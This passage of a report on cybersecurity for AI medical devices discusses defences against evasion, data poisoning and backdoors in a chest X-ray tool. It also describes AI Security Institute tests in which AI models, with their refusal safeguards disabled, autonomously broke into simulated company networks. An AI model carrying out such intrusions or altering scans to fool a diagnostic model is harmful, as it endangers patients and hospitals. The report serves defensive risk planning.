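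Defences can also be hard to add later, though there seem to be no published figures comparing early and late security fixes for AI devices. A working patch for the Contec patient monitor took about six months and removed networking altogether. If Contec had designed the monitor to accept only files with its own digital signature, the hidden function would have been much less useful to an attacker.

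Many defences against attacks on a model are useful even if nobody ever attacks one.

| Defence | Attack on the model that it hinders | Ordinary attack that it also hinders | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed images | Evasion on the way to the AI server | Crude edits to a scan | None |
| Limited accounts | Evasion, theft of weights | Ransomware, theft of records | None |
| Logs | Repeated attempts to find a change that works | Most intrusions, if someone reads the logs | None |
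| Records of who supplied and labelled training images | Data poisoning | Few | None |
| Adversarial training | Evasion | None | Often a loss |

Bloomberg Government lists authentication, cryptography and logging among the controls that the FDA recommends for medical devices in general. A company that already has these controls has done much to protect its model's input, so the dispute is about extra work such as keeping training records and testing the model against attacks.

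But the X-ray tool's manufacturer usually doesn't make the X-ray machine, so it can't ensure that the machine signs its images. It can more easily require an encrypted connection on which the PACS and the AI server check each other's identity. This would stop an intruder from changing images between the two systems, but not from changing them earlier or inside the PACS. A manufacturer that relies on this connection should tell hospitals that it doesn't prevent those other changes.

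### AI systems that can break into networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can attack simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported. The testers had planted a route in that network for models to find.

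The institute then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted attack route. Its designers made a threat model and had the design reviewed for security (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On December 1, the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra had compromised the network in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, half of which took no more than about 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time.

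The test conditions helped the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking, and the network had automatic defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models had no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

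The result matters for medical devices because an outsider attacking a device's AI model usually has to get into the hospital's network, reach the images, and find a change that fools the model. The test is good evidence that AI can help with the first two steps once an attacker has a foothold. An attacker can get one by phishing, and a stolen employee account would give them login details that the AI models in the test didn't have. An alert security team might still catch an attack that takes 15 hours. But Zero Energy followed good security practice, while some hospitals have old equipment and send scans unencrypted.

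Both Astra models tested their own ideas and built their own tools, so they could plausibly help someone write software that alters X-rays automatically. This is a guess, because the institute didn't ask the models to fool a medical AI system and nobody has reported testing that task.

OpenAI's safeguards should stop many people from using GPT-6.2 Astra this way, but they don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the AI Security Institute, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on hacking tasks in 2025, and the gap later narrowed. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if the gap were 6 to 10 months, an open-weight model could match it between May and September 2027. It could take longer, because the institute warned that open-weight models might not repeat the biggest recent advances. Still, a device the FDA clears next spring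 will probably be in use by then.

A manufacturer can therefore no longer rate evasion as difficult just because an attacker would need to enter the hospital's network. The FDA's advice to assume a hostile network is now a sensible starting point, though it could have seemed excessive when breaking in took a skilled team.

### Would easier break-ins change what attackers want?

The Zero Energy test doesn't show that anyone wants to make a medical device give wrong answers. The models attacked the network because the testers told them to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

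According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in late November, measured since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new. These attackers seem to be using AI to carry out familiar kinds of attack more often.

An attacker who wants money has a reason to act if:

p × V > C

Here p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of trying. Easier break-ins lower C for both ransomware and evasion, so ransomware should remain the better way to make money. But evasion could become worthwhile for people who would never have paid for a skilled intruder. Suppose a fraudster could make $5,000 by altering a scan and has a one in five chance of success. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so it makes no sense if the break-in costs $20,000, but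 it might if the break-in costs a few hundred dollars. Someone who wants to hurt a particular patient may not care about profit, but would also find it easier to try.

Past frequency is therefore still a good guide to what a hospital should expect next month, but a poor one to the whole life of a device, because the record comes almost entirely from years when break-ins needed more human skill. The institute estimated in February that the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long they take human experts, had doubled in length every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. The trend may not last, but a manufacturer that plans to sell a device for five years can't safely assume that it will stop soon.

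### Which threats to rule out, test or monitor

A manufacturer can keep its security file proportionate by handling each AI threat with the least work that is effective. It can rule out a threat by design if one control blocks the attack route with little downside for patients, test a threat if the danger depends on how the model behaves, and monitor what may change after release. The FDA's draft doesn't sort threats this way, so the table below is only a suggestion for the chest X-ray tool.

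| Approach | Threat | What the manufacturer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out | Altered X-rays between the PACS and the AI server | Require a connection on which both systems prove their identity |
| Rule out | Corrupted updates | Make the server reject any update without a valid signature |
| Rule out | Poisoning by X-rays received in use | Lock the model |
| Test | Evasion by other routes | Measure how often altered images fool the model, for changes of several sizes |
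| Test | Poisoning before release | Check accuracy on outside data and for each group of patients, and keep training records |
| Test | Membership inference | Compare the attack with guessing, if being in the training data would reveal something sensitive |
| Monitor | Attacks and faults that the tests missed | Watch for missing results, shifts in the share of flagged cases and unusual numbers of requests |

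The controls need testing too, including whether the AI server refuses a connection from an impostor.

The evasion test doesn't need a pass mark. Even if tiny changes fool the model every time, the manufacturer can argue that the risk is acceptable because the connection is protected and a radiologist reads every X-ray. Its file should include the bad result and explain why it chose to protect the connection instead of using adversarial training, which would make the model miss more cases. Training records matter more for poisoning, because tests can't rule out a backdoor. A small company can keep these records cheaply if it starts when the first images arrive.

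The same evasion result would be much less acceptable for a system that diagnoses eye disease without a clinician. Its manufacturer might have to accept some loss of accuracy, or send a random sample of negative results to a specialist. A fixed limit on each dose would make a system that controls an insulin pump less harmful when it receives false readings, whether from an attacker or a faulty sensor.

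The file should also list what would reopen a decision, such as a confirmed attack on a similar product. The X-ray tool's manufacturer would also need to reconsider evasion if hospitals stopped having a radiologist read the X-rays that the tool didn't flag, or if the tool began to return an exact score, which would make it easier for an attacker to find an image alteration that works.
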